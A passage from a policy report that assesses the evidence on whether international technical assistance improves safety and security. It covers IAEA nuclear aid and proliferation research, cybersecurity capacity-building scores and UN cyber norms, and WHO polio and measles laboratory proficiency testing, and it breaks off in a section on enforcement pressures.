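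GAO found that the Agency also didn't routinely check whether work had continued after projects finished. This is probably the most important gap, because safety depends on what people do years after the equipment arrives. The Agency had at least surveyed some former fellows in 2005 about their current work and their opinion of the programme.

Some of this has improved. The IAEA's *Management of Technical Cooperation for Development* reports that all the project designs for 2024 and 2025 were of good quality. A well-designed project should at least have a baseline, but a rating of the design doesn't measure what the project achieved. In June 2026, the EU (2026) noted the Agency's efforts to use verifiable indicators to assess results and whether they last, so governments were still discussing this problem 19 years after the auditors raised it.

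The European Union ran its own nuclear safety assistance, mostly for countries with Soviet-designed reactors. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed the early programmes in 1998 and criticised their slow delivery. It later published *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). The three countries had agreed to close eight old reactors as a condition of joining the EU, which then helped pay to dismantle them. The auditors found progress but also delays in important projects.

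Audits like these can show whether the money produced the promised work, but not how much the risk of an accident fell. They also can't show that assistance led these three countries to close their reactors, because EU membership was worth far more to them than the help. Still, closing a dangerous reactor improves safety more, and more certainly, than anything in the Model Project's tables.

### Did peaceful help also spread weapons?

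Nuclear assistance could also make the world less safe if a government used what it learned to build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested statistically whether countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a weapon, after allowing for other influences such as military threats. His data covered more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries had signed between 1950 and 2000.

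Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The association held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists. He argued that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme, which makes the bomb more tempting when a dangerous rival appears.

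*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) divides the IAEA's own assistance into projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, and other technical cooperation. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to be engaged in a weapons programme. The distinction matters for safety work because a course on hospital X-rays teaches almost nothing about making bomb material.

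Both studies face a selection effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so civilian help and the pursuit of weapons would be correlated even if the help contributed nothing. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because governments hide their plans for weapons. Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases strongly influences the estimates. Even a doubled or tripled risk may be very small for a typical recipient.

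Other researchers have disputed how far the danger extends. Matthew Kroenig argued that it comes from sensitive help, such as equipment for enriching uranium, rather than from civilian cooperation in general. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that a civilian programme increases a country's technical ability but also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. His finding doesn't directly contradict Brown and Kaplow's, because having a power programme is different from receiving fuel-cycle assistance, but it is evidence against a general claim that civilian nuclear technology leads to weapons.

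The US State Department defended the IAEA programme on narrower grounds. It told GAO that nobody had shown that any technical cooperation project in a country it listed as a sponsor of terrorism had contributed to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that the department didn't have enough information to be confident of this. American laboratories had reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, but for 97 percent of them the reviewers had seen only the title. They found possible weapons risks in 43 of the 1,565, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those.

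A project's title can be a poor guide to what the project involves. A 2006 request from Iran was titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran wanted help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak, which it said would make medical isotopes but which could also have produced plutonium for weapons. The Agency's staff approved the proposal, but the Board rejected it after the United States and other members objected.

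## Has cybersecurity capacity building made countries more secure?

Serious radiation accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether assistance prevents them. Cyberattacks happen every day, so it should be easier to tell whether cybersecurity assistance works. Researchers have rated the cybersecurity of more than ninety countries, and many of those rated again had improved, but there is very little evidence on whether this led to fewer successful attacks.

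### What countries receive, and from whom

Advisers help governments write national cybersecurity strategies, draft laws against computer crime, train staff and set up incident response teams. The Inter-American Development Bank's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2025) lists all four among the Bank's services in Latin America and the Caribbean. A government that prefers to write its own strategy can use the *Guide to Developing a National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), which ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published with the World Bank. The guide had 37 contributors, including the Arab League and Deloitte.

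The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, founded in the Netherlands in 2015, helps keep track of which of the many providers is helping whom. It brings governments, companies and other organisations together to share knowledge and find money for projects. It has more than 60 members, according to MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*. The United States was a founding member, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2026. His administration called the Forum duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities, according to ITIF's *America’s Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026). The charge of duplication is odd because the Forum exists largely to coordinate other organisations' projects.

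Regional centres do much of the teaching. Singapore pledged 30 million Singapore dollars over five years for the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence, which teaches technical skills to response teams, and strategy, law and international norms to other officials. The European Union supports a similar centre, LAC4, for Latin America and the Caribbean.

Antigua and Barbuda recently joined LAC4. It took part in a regional crisis exercise in 2022 and later completed an advanced course on incident response, which helped it prepare for the 2024 cricket World Cup. But it has no national strategy, and it evidently lost the ability to run a response team, since the government is now re-establishing one that the country used to have.

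### How a country gets its score

Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre developed a maturity model, a scale that rates how developed a country's cybersecurity arrangements are. The centre's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM) 2021 Edition* (2021) covers five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. These contain 23 factors, such as incident response, and almost 800 indicators. Most factors have several aspects, and each aspect gets a stage from 1 to 5.

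One aspect covers how a country organises its response to serious attacks.

| Stage | What the country has |
|---|---|
| 1. Start-up | No national response team |
| 2. Formative | Perhaps a team, but without enough money, skills or settled procedures |
| 3. Established | A team with the resources, skills, written procedures and legal powers it needs, and agreed ways of working with companies and other public bodies |
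| 4. Strategic | A team that also shares information about threats regularly and runs exercises across industries |
| 5. Dynamic | A response that adapts as threats change, and a country that contributes to international best practice |

Suppose a country has a response team of eight people with legal powers and written procedures, but no agreement with the electricity company about who should call whom during an attack. A country has to meet every indicator in a stage to reach it, so this one stays at stage 2. It can move to stage 3 if a foreign adviser helps the team and the company draw up an arrangement and the country can show that the arrangement works.

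To assign the stages, two to four researchers usually visit the country for three or four days. They hold about ten two-hour discussions with groups of 5 to 15 people, such as police officers, bankers and response-team staff. At least two groups discuss each dimension. The researchers give more weight to the most credible answers instead of counting votes, then check them against documents. The government then reviews the draft and agrees on the stages with the researchers. Officials can correct mistakes this way, but they also have an interest in a higher score.

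The Oxford model requires evidence that arrangements work, which makes it better than a list of laws and offices. But a country can reach stage 3 for its response team without measuring whether the team has reduced harm from attacks. The model requires such an evaluation only at the higher stages, which very few countries have reached.

### What the scores went with in 73 countries

*Cybersecurity capacity-building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) compared the cybersecurity maturity scores of 73 countries with their internet users' experiences. The estimates here come from a 2020 version of the paper. Researchers visited 42 of the countries, and the other 31, in Latin America and the Caribbean, filled in questionnaires. The average score was 1.67 out of 5, and 58 countries scored below 2.

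Creese and colleagues used regressions to estimate how outcomes differed between countries with different scores but the same income per person, number of internet users and share of people online.

| Outcome | Countries with data | Estimated difference for a score one stage higher | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of software that is unlicensed | 40 | 18 percentage points lower | Yes |
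| Share of computers that encounter malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower | No |
| Individuals' use of digital technology, from 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Businesses' use of digital technology, from 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government's use of digital technology, from 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |
| Citizens' freedom and say in government, from about −2.5 to 2.5 | 73 | 0.56 higher | Yes |

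They concluded that capacity building "does matter". But only the malware figure comes close to measuring security, and it's the one result that could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 5. On average, 23 percent of computers encountered malware, so the data are compatible with capacity cutting encounters by more than half or making no difference. The measure is also imperfect because security software can report an encounter when it has blocked the malware.

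The result on unlicensed software is relevant to security because, as Creese and colleagues pointed out, unlicensed programs may not receive automatic security updates. Having fewer of them probably leaves fewer computers exposed, but this indicates vulnerability rather than actual breaches. A full stage is also a large difference when almost four-fifths of the countries score between 1 and 2.

### Does this show that assistance works?

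Creese and colleagues measured countries' cybersecurity maturity but not how much assistance they had received. Their data can't distinguish a country that trained its own experts from one that relied on foreign donors if both had the same score. Even if maturity makes people safer, assistance improves security only if it raises maturity, which the study didn't test. Donors may also choose countries with low scores, in which case the countries that got the most help could look the worst.

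The effects of wealth and maturity are hard to separate. Among the countries with data on unlicensed software, the correlation between income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the maturity score was 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few countries that scored unusually well or badly for their income. Those that scored well may also have had more competent governments, which could reduce piracy in other ways, and the regressions didn't control for the quality of government.

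Internet use could also cause maturity rather than result from it. A government that moves tax and benefit payments online has more to protect, so it has a reason to set up a response team. The study used one score for each country, so it can't show which came first.

Some of the outcomes are measured at least partly by opinion. The measure of citizens' freedom and say in government is based on perceptions, and the scores for the use of digital technology draw partly on a survey of executives. The freedom measure also overlaps with the Oxford model, which counts respect for free expression as part of cybersecurity capacity, so greater freedom may itself raise a country's maturity score.

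Shillair, Esteve-González and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Education, Awareness Raising, and Training Initiatives*, examined education and training, the part of the model closest to what a trainer provides. They had scores for 80 countries and combined seven measures of internet use into one index, for which 47 countries had complete data. Countries one stage higher on education and training scored 1.31 higher on the index. Controlling for income and internet use reduced the difference to 0.38, so those two factors accounted for about seven-tenths of the original difference.

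When Shillair and colleagues examined the seven measures separately, only e-participation, which covers how governments use online services to inform and consult citizens, had a statistically significant link to training. A government can consult its citizens online and still have poor security. None of the seven measured attacks or losses. The closest was the number of secure internet servers, and its estimated link to training was small and far from significant.

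Selection effects could affect both studies. Shillair and colleagues noted that governments usually ask for the reviews, so the sample includes many that already cared about cybersecurity. That could make training look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

They also read the reviews of 23 countries to find out why scores for education and training were so low. Skilled staff often left government for better-paid jobs in companies or abroad, and new employees didn't learn what their predecessors had known. The number of certificates issued doesn't reflect these losses. If ten officials take a course and eight leave within two years, the ministry has only two trained people left, even if the training was excellent.

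### Higher scores in Latin America and the Caribbean

Repeat reviews are more informative than a single review because they show whether countries change. By April 2024, researchers had carried out 138 assessments in 94 countries, and 44 of these were reassessments, according to the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *A Decade of Research on Cybersecurity Capacity*.

The largest set covers 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Inter-American Development Bank reported that their average scores rose in all five dimensions between 2020 and 2025. The biggest increase was in arrangements for people to report software flaws responsibly, followed by channels for reporting online crime. Organisations may neglect both practices simply because nobody has set them up, so assistance could plausibly have helped.

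The report accurately calls this an increase in "perceived maturity". The scores came mainly from an online questionnaire sent to governments. The organisers compared the answers with other sources, then confirmed them with the same governments. The model had also changed since 2020, so the organisers adjusted the older scores to match. Officials who have spent five years working on cybersecurity may well believe their country has improved, and they may be right, but they aren't neutral judges. The Bank isn't neutral either, because it provides assistance and helped produce the report.

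Laws were the most developed area, as they had been in the IAEA's Model Project on radiation protection. Software quality and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, remained among the weakest. Most of the region's countries now have a national strategy, but the Bank's president, Ilan Goldfajn, wrote that only 13 have the means to carry theirs out effectively and only 9 are equipped to protect critical infrastructure. Some of the other strategies may be surface adoption, while others may be sincere plans that still lack funding.

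Even if countries did become more secure, that wouldn't show that assistance was the cause, because governments had other good reasons to spend more on security. The pandemic pushed more services online in these years, and Costa Rica's ransomware emergency showed how much damage an attack could do.

### Why so few people have measured security

Oxford researchers have since turned to evaluating individual projects. In NRD Cyber Security's *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, Carolin Weisser Harris of the Oxford centre and Phil Sheriff of Royal Holloway, University of London, distinguished three kinds of result. Outputs are what a project delivers, such as 50 trained officials. Outcomes are the resulting changes in behaviour, which might show up as a smaller proportion of successful attacks. Impact is the longer-term effect, such as less harm from cybercrime.

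By this standard, a new cybercrime law is an output, and the investigations and prosecutions that follow from it are outcomes. A donor could count these outcomes cheaply, but a rise could mean either that the police had improved or that crime had increased.

Weisser Harris and Sheriff said that donors must pay for evaluation, the organisations running projects must carry it out, and recipients must share their data. Recipients may be the most reluctant, since a ministry that reports every successful attack could look worse than one that hides them. The researchers' next steps were to classify types of project, look for gaps in the evidence and study individual cases. This is sensible groundwork, but it shows how little anyone had established after a decade of country reviews.

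At the Oxford centre's 2024 conference, Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who directs a digital policy institute in Berlin, also pointed to the lack of hard data on impact. Success is easy to overlook. She said that her country, Estonia, had escaped the NotPetya malware of 2017 because it had installed the necessary updates in time, and that politicians could then dismiss the threat.

Ukraine is probably the most encouraging case. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and the country received a lot of foreign help in the following years, some of it from Britain and Estonia. In April 2022, its national response team and the Slovak security company ESET said they had stopped another attack on the electricity grid. Hackers still caused an outage that October, according to the security company Mandiant. Ukraine was also at war, so it had an unusually strong reason to use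 what it learned, and foreign companies were defending some of its networks themselves. A country that faces less danger might get much less from the same training.

### The UN's eleven norms

Training can also be aimed at changing how governments use their own hackers. In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to be guided by them.

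Some of the norms call for restraint. For example, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack its incident response teams, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful attacks. A government doesn't need training to refrain from attacking. Other norms call for action, such as protecting infrastructure at home, reporting software flaws and responding when another state asks for help. Training could make a difference here, because a government can fail to do these things for lack of skilled people.

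The ASEAN countries accepted all eleven norms in principle in 2018, and the centre in Singapore trains their officials to apply them. No published study seems to have examined whether states behave differently after such training. Comparing the cyberattacks they carry out would reveal little, because many of the countries that receive training have small hacking forces or none, and would probably have kept to the norms of restraint anyway. Comparing how quickly trained and untrained governments answer requests for help would be more useful. The UN has kept a directory of national contacts since 2024 and sends them test messages, so some of the data may already exist.

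In the Oxford model, a country's rating for international engagement depends on whether it follows and influences debates about cyber policy. A government could score well by speaking often at the UN while its hackers broke the norms. In the 2025 reviews, Latin American and Caribbean governments rated this engagement as one of the strongest parts of their work on national strategy. That suggests they have learned to take part in these debates, which has some value for small countries that used to be left out.

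The record of the most capable states is worse. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day hackers caused the blackout in Ukraine. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included the blackout and NotPetya, which spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Russia denies responsibility. If the charges are right, a state that had helped write the norms broke one of the most important almost immediately and kept breaking it. Its officers clearly did not lack technical skill, so this looks like the kind of violation Downs and colleagues had in mind.

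Other cases are more ambiguous, because the norm covers activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its use. A state that has gained access to another country's networks could argue that it hasn't broken the norm until it switches something off. In 2024, the United States and its allies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies this. In 2019, the *New York Times* reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied.

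The norms may still have prevented some attacks. Governments cite them when they accuse each other, so an attacker can expect some embarrassment if other countries identify it. But nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected, and a government that held back may have feared retaliation more than breaking a norm.

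## How did WHO laboratory networks raise the quality of testing?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, coordinates networks of laboratories that are tested every year on samples whose contents the sender already knows, so their mistakes can be counted. The results show whether people who received help then did the work correctly. They show this more directly than the records of nuclear safety or cybersecurity assistance do. For example, nobody can count the cyberattacks that a government decided against.

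### Three tiers of polio laboratories

In 1988, WHO's member states set out to eradicate polio, a virus that can paralyse children. Other illnesses cause similar paralysis, so a doctor can't confirm polio by examining a child, and a laboratory has to test the child's stool for the virus. *Status of the Global Laboratory Network for Poliomyelitis Eradication, 1994-1996*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a network of 87 laboratories in three tiers.

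The 67 national laboratories tested stool from children who had suddenly become paralysed. They sent any poliovirus they found to one of 14 regional reference laboratories, which confirmed the type and worked out whether the virus was wild or came from the oral vaccine, which contains live virus. Six specialised laboratories sequenced the most important viruses. The genetic sequences can show whether a case came from abroad and how long ago two cases shared a source.

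Laboratories sent samples up the tiers and received confirmed results back. The specialised laboratories also sent out reagents (the substances a test needs to work), wrote training materials, and taught visiting staff at the bench. This arrangement lets a national laboratory contribute before it is very good, because it can pass difficult samples to a more experienced laboratory.

Laboratories in the Americas put the results to immediate use by tracking the region's eight native strains of wild poliovirus as they disappeared one by one, until the last case in 1991.

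### One round of testing

These yearly checks are called proficiency tests or external quality assessment. The organiser has an answer key, which the institutes in the joint AI tests lacked for many of their questions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of External Molecular Proficiency Testing in the Global Polio Laboratory Network* (2024) describes how CDC ran the test in 2021 and 2022, when the network had grown to more than 120 laboratories.

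CDC designed a panel, the set of samples that each laboratory receives. It had ten tubes of dried, non-infectious genetic material, labelled only "Unknown A" to "Unknown J". Some tubes held one type of poliovirus, some held a mixture, and some held no poliovirus. There were five versions of the panel, and CDC didn't tell laboratories which one they had, so a laboratory that copied another's answers risked getting them wrong.

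Staff then tested the tubes with the kit they use for real cases. They had to name the type of poliovirus in each, decide whether it was wild or related to the vaccine, and recognise results that were too unclear to report. They sent CDC their answers along with the raw files from their machines. A grader can usually tell from the files, but not from a wrong answer alone, whether the technician set the machine to detect the wrong dye, misread a curve, or typed the wrong virus into the form.

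A CDC specialist scored each laboratory out of 100, with a pass mark of 90, and explained every deduction. Laboratories that failed had to find the cause with help from WHO's regional coordinator, and some practised on old data files before receiving a second panel. After a second failure, the coordinators recommended a training course.

Of the 123 laboratories CDC invited in 2021, 118 sent in results and 105 passed at the first attempt. Eight of the 13 that failed passed a second panel. In 2022, 118 of 129 invited laboratories passed at the first attempt, and seven of the nine that failed passed later. After the feedback, errors in setting up the test fell from 26 in 2021 to 13 in 2022, but the share of laboratories that misreported their results rose from 9 to 14 percent.

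The score also counts towards accreditation, the formal recognition that a laboratory meets a stated standard. When WHO's polio programme began accrediting laboratories in 1996, it used six criteria: prompt and complete reporting, a minimum number of samples, accuracy on real samples, the proficiency score, an annual on-site inspection of how staff worked, and a minimum rate of finding other viruses. The last criterion is a check on routine work. Related viruses are common in children's stool, so a laboratory that finds them in fewer than 10 percent of its samples is probably failing to grow viruses properly and might miss polio too.

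### What "92 percent" meant

The early scores were low partly because the tests were hard. Between 1994 and 1996, national laboratories took 100 tests of five stool samples each and got 332 of the 500 samples (66 percent) completely right. A sample could contain up to three types of poliovirus, and a laboratory that found only two of the three got it wrong. Laboratories correctly identified 90 percent of the samples with one type but only 33 percent of those with three. Samples with more than one type were much more common in the tests than in real life.

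The most important question for a national laboratory was whether a sample contained any poliovirus. The laboratories' sensitivity, the share of samples containing the virus that they reported as positive, was 92 percent. Their specificity, the share of samples without the virus that they reported as negative, was 91 percent. Both measures are necessary because a laboratory could reach 100 percent sensitivity by calling every sample positive.

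What these scores mean in practice depends on how common the virus is, even though both sound excellent. Suppose a laboratory with these scores tests 1,000 samples.

| Samples that contain poliovirus | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 81 | 53 percent |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 9 percent |

As polio disappears from a country, most of the national laboratory's positive results will be wrong, even though its staff are as careful as before. The regional laboratory can correct these false positives when it retests the positive samples, but it can't correct false negatives, because the national laboratory has no reason to send on a sample it believes is negative. Training at the lowest tier should therefore focus first on sensitivity.

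In 2021 and 2022, 85 to 92 percent of invited laboratories passed, which shows that most laboratories were very good at identifying polioviruses, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing these results with the 66 percent from the 1990s can't show how much the network had improved since 1996, because the older figure counts samples and the newer one counts laboratories. The older panels also contained stool, from which staff had to grow the virus, while the newer ones contained purified genetic material. A Dutch institute separately tests how well laboratories grow viruses.

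### Raising the standard a little each year

WHO's network for measles and rubella gives better evidence of change, because its organisers recorded how many laboratories followed a particular practice. Most of its more than 700 laboratories look for antibodies in blood, but some also look for the viruses' genetic material. CDC began a proficiency test for this second method in 2014 with 22 laboratories, according to *Building Quality Control for Molecular Assays in the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network* (2024). By 2022, the number taking part had risen to 119 for measles and 108 for rubella.

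Unlike the polio laboratories, these laboratories can choose their own kits and methods. This makes grading harder, because the graders have to understand many different tests. But a laboratory can keep a method that works, and a fault in one kit won't produce wrong results everywhere at once.

The organisers raise the standard gradually. In the first year, they comment on a new requirement without scoring it. In the second, it is worth a few points, so a laboratory that ignores it can still pass. After that, it is worth more.

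One requirement was to check for bad samples. If a nurse takes a throat swab badly, the laboratory will find no measles virus on it even if the patient has measles. Staff can catch this by also testing for a human gene. If that is missing too, the negative result is meaningless. In 2017, 10 of 35 laboratories ran their tests without this check, but by 2022 only 1 of 98 did. Some of the improvement came from new members that used the check from the start, but at least nine of the original ten must have adopted it or left the scheme. The number of failures stayed low throughout.

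This is good evidence that an organiser can change a technical routine by explaining it, waiting, and then scoring laboratories on it. But the laboratories also had practical reasons to pass. A laboratory must pass to get most of its molecular kits and reagents from the network's supplier, and one that fails the genetic sequencing part may not submit sequences to the global databases.

Laboratories that fail can be retested. In the 2022 round, 14 of 105 laboratories failed the measles test, but only 6 still failed after retesting.

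Japan runs a national scheme with much lower stakes. Its National Institute of Infectious Diseases sends samples to local public laboratories so they can check their own work, but doesn't certify them. When it finds a problem, it offers advice and training. Between 68 and 79 laboratories took part in each measles and rubella exercise, and most gave correct answers. These laboratories had been testing under national guidelines for years, so their results don't show whether such a scheme would work for laboratories new to testing.

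### When the staff know it is a test

Laboratory staff know which samples are part of a proficiency test, so their manager can give those samples to the best technician, open fresh reagents and repeat every measurement. The score then reflects the laboratory's best work rather than the routine testing that patients depend on.

The measles test is also easier than real work in some ways. Its samples contain medium to high amounts of measles virus and very high amounts of rubella virus, because they must survive a long journey in the heat. A laboratory that misses weak infections could still pass. CDC planned to add weaker samples in 2024, at first without scoring them. Laboratories also have three months to return their answers, but should report a real case within four days. The organisers admit that some laboratories may share their answers, which is one reason this panel, too, comes in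 several versions.

The best protection is to check routine work too. In the measles and rubella network, national laboratories are supposed to send a tenth of their patients' blood samples to a regional laboratory, which retests them. Staff can't easily prepare for this, because they have already reported the results.

Many laboratories in West Africa skip it. *The African measles and rubella laboratory network* (Dosseh, Bwaka and Masresha, 2025) compared the region's first ten years of records with the next eleven.

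| Yearly average | 2004–2013 | 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Working laboratories | 17 | 20 |
| Blood samples received | 513 | 11,576 |
| Laboratories that passed the antibody test | 97 percent | 93 percent |
| Lowest pass rate in any year | 80 percent | 71 percent |
| Results sent on time | 87 percent | 81 percent |
| Laboratories that sent any samples for retesting | 12 | 12 |

On average, 12 of 17 laboratories sent at least one batch for retesting in the first period, and 12 of 20 in the second. So laboratories skip retesting, the hardest check to prepare for, more often than any other check. At the end of 2024, 68 percent of the laboratories had only provisional accreditation, although nearly all were passing the yearly test.

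The pass rate fell from 97 percent in the early years to 93 percent, but it had little room to rise. Keeping it that high while the number of samples grew more than twentyfold is arguably a bigger achievement than the original 97 percent. The slower results are more worrying, because health workers need to know about a measles outbreak within days. Dosseh and colleagues reported that some laboratories frequently ran short of test kits as samples increased, a problem that more training would not have fixed.

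### Where scores stayed low

WHO launched a broader scheme for African laboratories in 2002, with much less encouraging results. *External quality assessment of national public health laboratories in Africa, 2002–2009* (Frean, Perovic and colleagues, 2012) describes how South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases sent out samples three times a year. The scheme grew from 39 laboratories to 78.

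For most samples, the graders scored answers by how a mistake would have affected an imaginary patient. The best answer scored 4. An error with little or no effect on treatment scored 3, one that could cause a minor error in diagnosis or treatment scored 1, and one that could cause a major error scored 0. Only a 3 or a 4 was acceptable.

| Task | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Finding tuberculosis bacteria under a microscope | 87 percent |
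| Naming the species of malaria parasite | 82 percent |
| Identifying the bacteria that cause meningitis | 69 percent |
| Identifying the bacteria that cause intestinal disease | 65 percent |
| Choosing which antibiotics to test against meningitis bacteria | 54 percent |
| Counting malaria parasites | 51 percent |
| Reporting which antibiotics work against meningitis bacteria | 25 percent |

About half of the parasite counts were unacceptable, even though a count only had to fall within 50 percent of the consensus. Laboratories also did worse on tuberculosis slides they stained themselves than on slides that arrived already stained.

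The organisers noticed early that laboratories had trouble with antibiotic susceptibility testing. They sent a written training exercise in 2004 and kept including samples that tested only this skill. But staff often lacked reliable antibiotic discs, control bacteria to check them against, or other reagents, which a written exercise can't supply. Frean and colleagues found no general upward trend in scores and concluded that proficiency testing alone doesn't always improve a laboratory. The number of participants doubled during these years, so low scores from weaker newcomers may have hidden some progress among the founding members.

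Laboratories may have performed worse than the scores suggest. Depending on the survey, between 63 and 93 percent of them returned results, and a laboratory that has run out of reagents or expects to do badly is probably less likely to reply. Suppose 100 laboratories receive a panel, 70 return results, and 56 pass. The organiser can report that 80 percent passed, although only 56 of the 100 have shown they can do the work. The polio figures avoid this problem because they count every laboratory that CDC invited.

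The polio network probably did better partly because its task was narrower. Its laboratories look for one virus with a kit that CDC supplies, while a microbiology laboratory has to recognise dozens of organisms. But the polio network also offered more help after a failure. In *The WHO AFRO external quality assessment programme (EQAP)*, Boeras, Peeling and colleagues (2016) similarly argued from the African surveys that proficiency tests should be part of a network that corrects the problems they find, as they are for polio and measles.

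### Training managers and awarding stars

A laboratory can fail a test because nobody ordered reagents, kept records or repaired the fridge. Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), a training programme that began in Rwanda in 2009, is designed to fix such problems.

Frean and colleagues cited a count of 340 accredited diagnostic laboratories in Africa, 312 of which were in South Africa. When accreditation is pass or fail, a laboratory far below the international standard gains little from improving slightly. WHO's African office therefore developed a scheme in which auditors score a laboratory on a checklist of 12 areas and award it between zero and five stars.

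SLMTA prepares laboratories for this audit. Staff attend workshops and carry out improvement projects in their own laboratory, and auditors score it before and after. A full round can take 18 months, according to *Quality matters in strengthening global laboratory medicine*, and 302 laboratories had finished one by the end of 2013. Yao and Luman (2014) reported in *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries* that laboratories in the programme averaged only 39 percent at the start and that 84 percent had no stars.

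*Working toward a sustainable laboratory quality improvement programme through country ownership* reports that the median score of six laboratories in Mozambique rose from 35 to 57 percent in a year. Five of the six earned at least one star. The laboratories improved most in areas such as customer service, purchasing and correcting mistakes, and least in areas such as equipment, safety and internal audits. Workshops don't provide money for new equipment, but that doesn't explain the weak result for internal audits.

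*Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda* reports that 46 of 47 Rwandan laboratories began with no stars, and that 42 had at least one within a year. Nobody compared them with similar laboratories outside the programme, but it seems unlikely that almost all of them would have improved so much in a year without it. The benefit to patients is less certain. A higher score makes correct results more likely, but the checklist rates how well a laboratory manages its work and doesn't measure whether its results are correct.

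The gains often didn't last. Most of the Rwandan laboratories got worse after the programme stopped, unlike five that continued to receive support. On the ladder of adoption, many had reached the stage of following the practices with help, but not the stage of making them routine. The five may also have differed in other ways, for instance if the programme had kept supporting the most promising laboratories.

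The results from Kenya were more hopeful. Maina, Mengo and colleagues (2014), in *Progressing beyond SLMTA*, followed five laboratories for a year after the programme ended. Independent auditors found that all five had kept improving, by a median of 38 percentage points. Decline isn't inevitable, then, but the Rwandan study covers far more laboratories and is probably a better guide to what usually happens when support ends.

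### After the American money stopped

In 2025, the measles and rubella network lost a much larger source of support, the CDC funding that had paid for it since it began about 25 years earlier. Michigan Public (2025) reported in March that President Trump's administration had cut this funding as part of its withdrawal from WHO, and that WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had warned that the network faced "imminent shutdown".

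The timing was bad because the network's workload had been growing. Its more than 760 laboratories had tested over 500,000 samples in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before, according to *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge*, from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). The network depended on CDC for money and also for the staff who designed and graded the molecular tests.

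In May 2025, the WHO Foundation (2025), which raises private money for WHO's work, appealed for $3.6 million to keep the network functioning and support 20 priority laboratories in Africa. It said the whole network needed $22 million. It raised $2 million that year, half of it from a single foundation.

The shutdown that Tedros feared doesn't seem to have happened. In *Disease Detection*, the WHO Foundation says the donations helped testing continue without interruption, and that the response helped contain outbreaks in 22 high-risk African countries. The foundation has good reason to describe its own appeal as a success, and its account doesn't cover how laboratories elsewhere fared.

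In August 2025, 24 laboratory directors and other senior experts from 15 African countries met in Mombasa, Kenya, to discuss problems that included cuts in American and European aid. Onywera, Njouom and colleagues (2026) report in *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks* that several countries had waited longer for reagents and had trouble servicing equipment and transporting samples. In a rapid survey of 30 countries, more than half relied on donors for their laboratories' core work, and half could not keep services going for more than three months without outside support.

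South Africa and Uganda coped better because their own governments paid for more of the work, though South African participants described disruptions too. The difference between countries suggests that who pays for the reagents matters at least as much as how well the staff were trained, since even a skilled technician can't confirm a case of measles without a test kit.

No proficiency results from after the cut seem to be public yet, so it is too early to say whether accuracy has fallen. The pass rate could be misleading when it appears, because a laboratory without reagents returns no answers, and the absence of a weaker laboratory would raise the rate. The number of laboratories that return a panel and the time they take to report real cases would probably show the damage sooner.

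## Was enforcement really absent from these programmes?

Nobody can fine or close a measles laboratory that fails its yearly test, but it can lose most of its supply of molecular test kits, so its manager has a practical reason to care about the score. Most of the programmes described so far included some pressure of this kind. If that pressure produced most of their results, the programmes are poor evidence of what technical assistance can achieve alone.

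### Pressures short of a legal penalty

A provider can put conditions on its aid, as the IAEA did when it refused to buy radiation sources for countries without adequate safety arrangements. An accrediting body can withdraw its recognition. Peer reviewers ask questions and expect answers. Publicity may lead outsiders, such as voters or investors, to react to a bad result. Restricting market access usually costs a country the most, because its companies can't sell something abroad.

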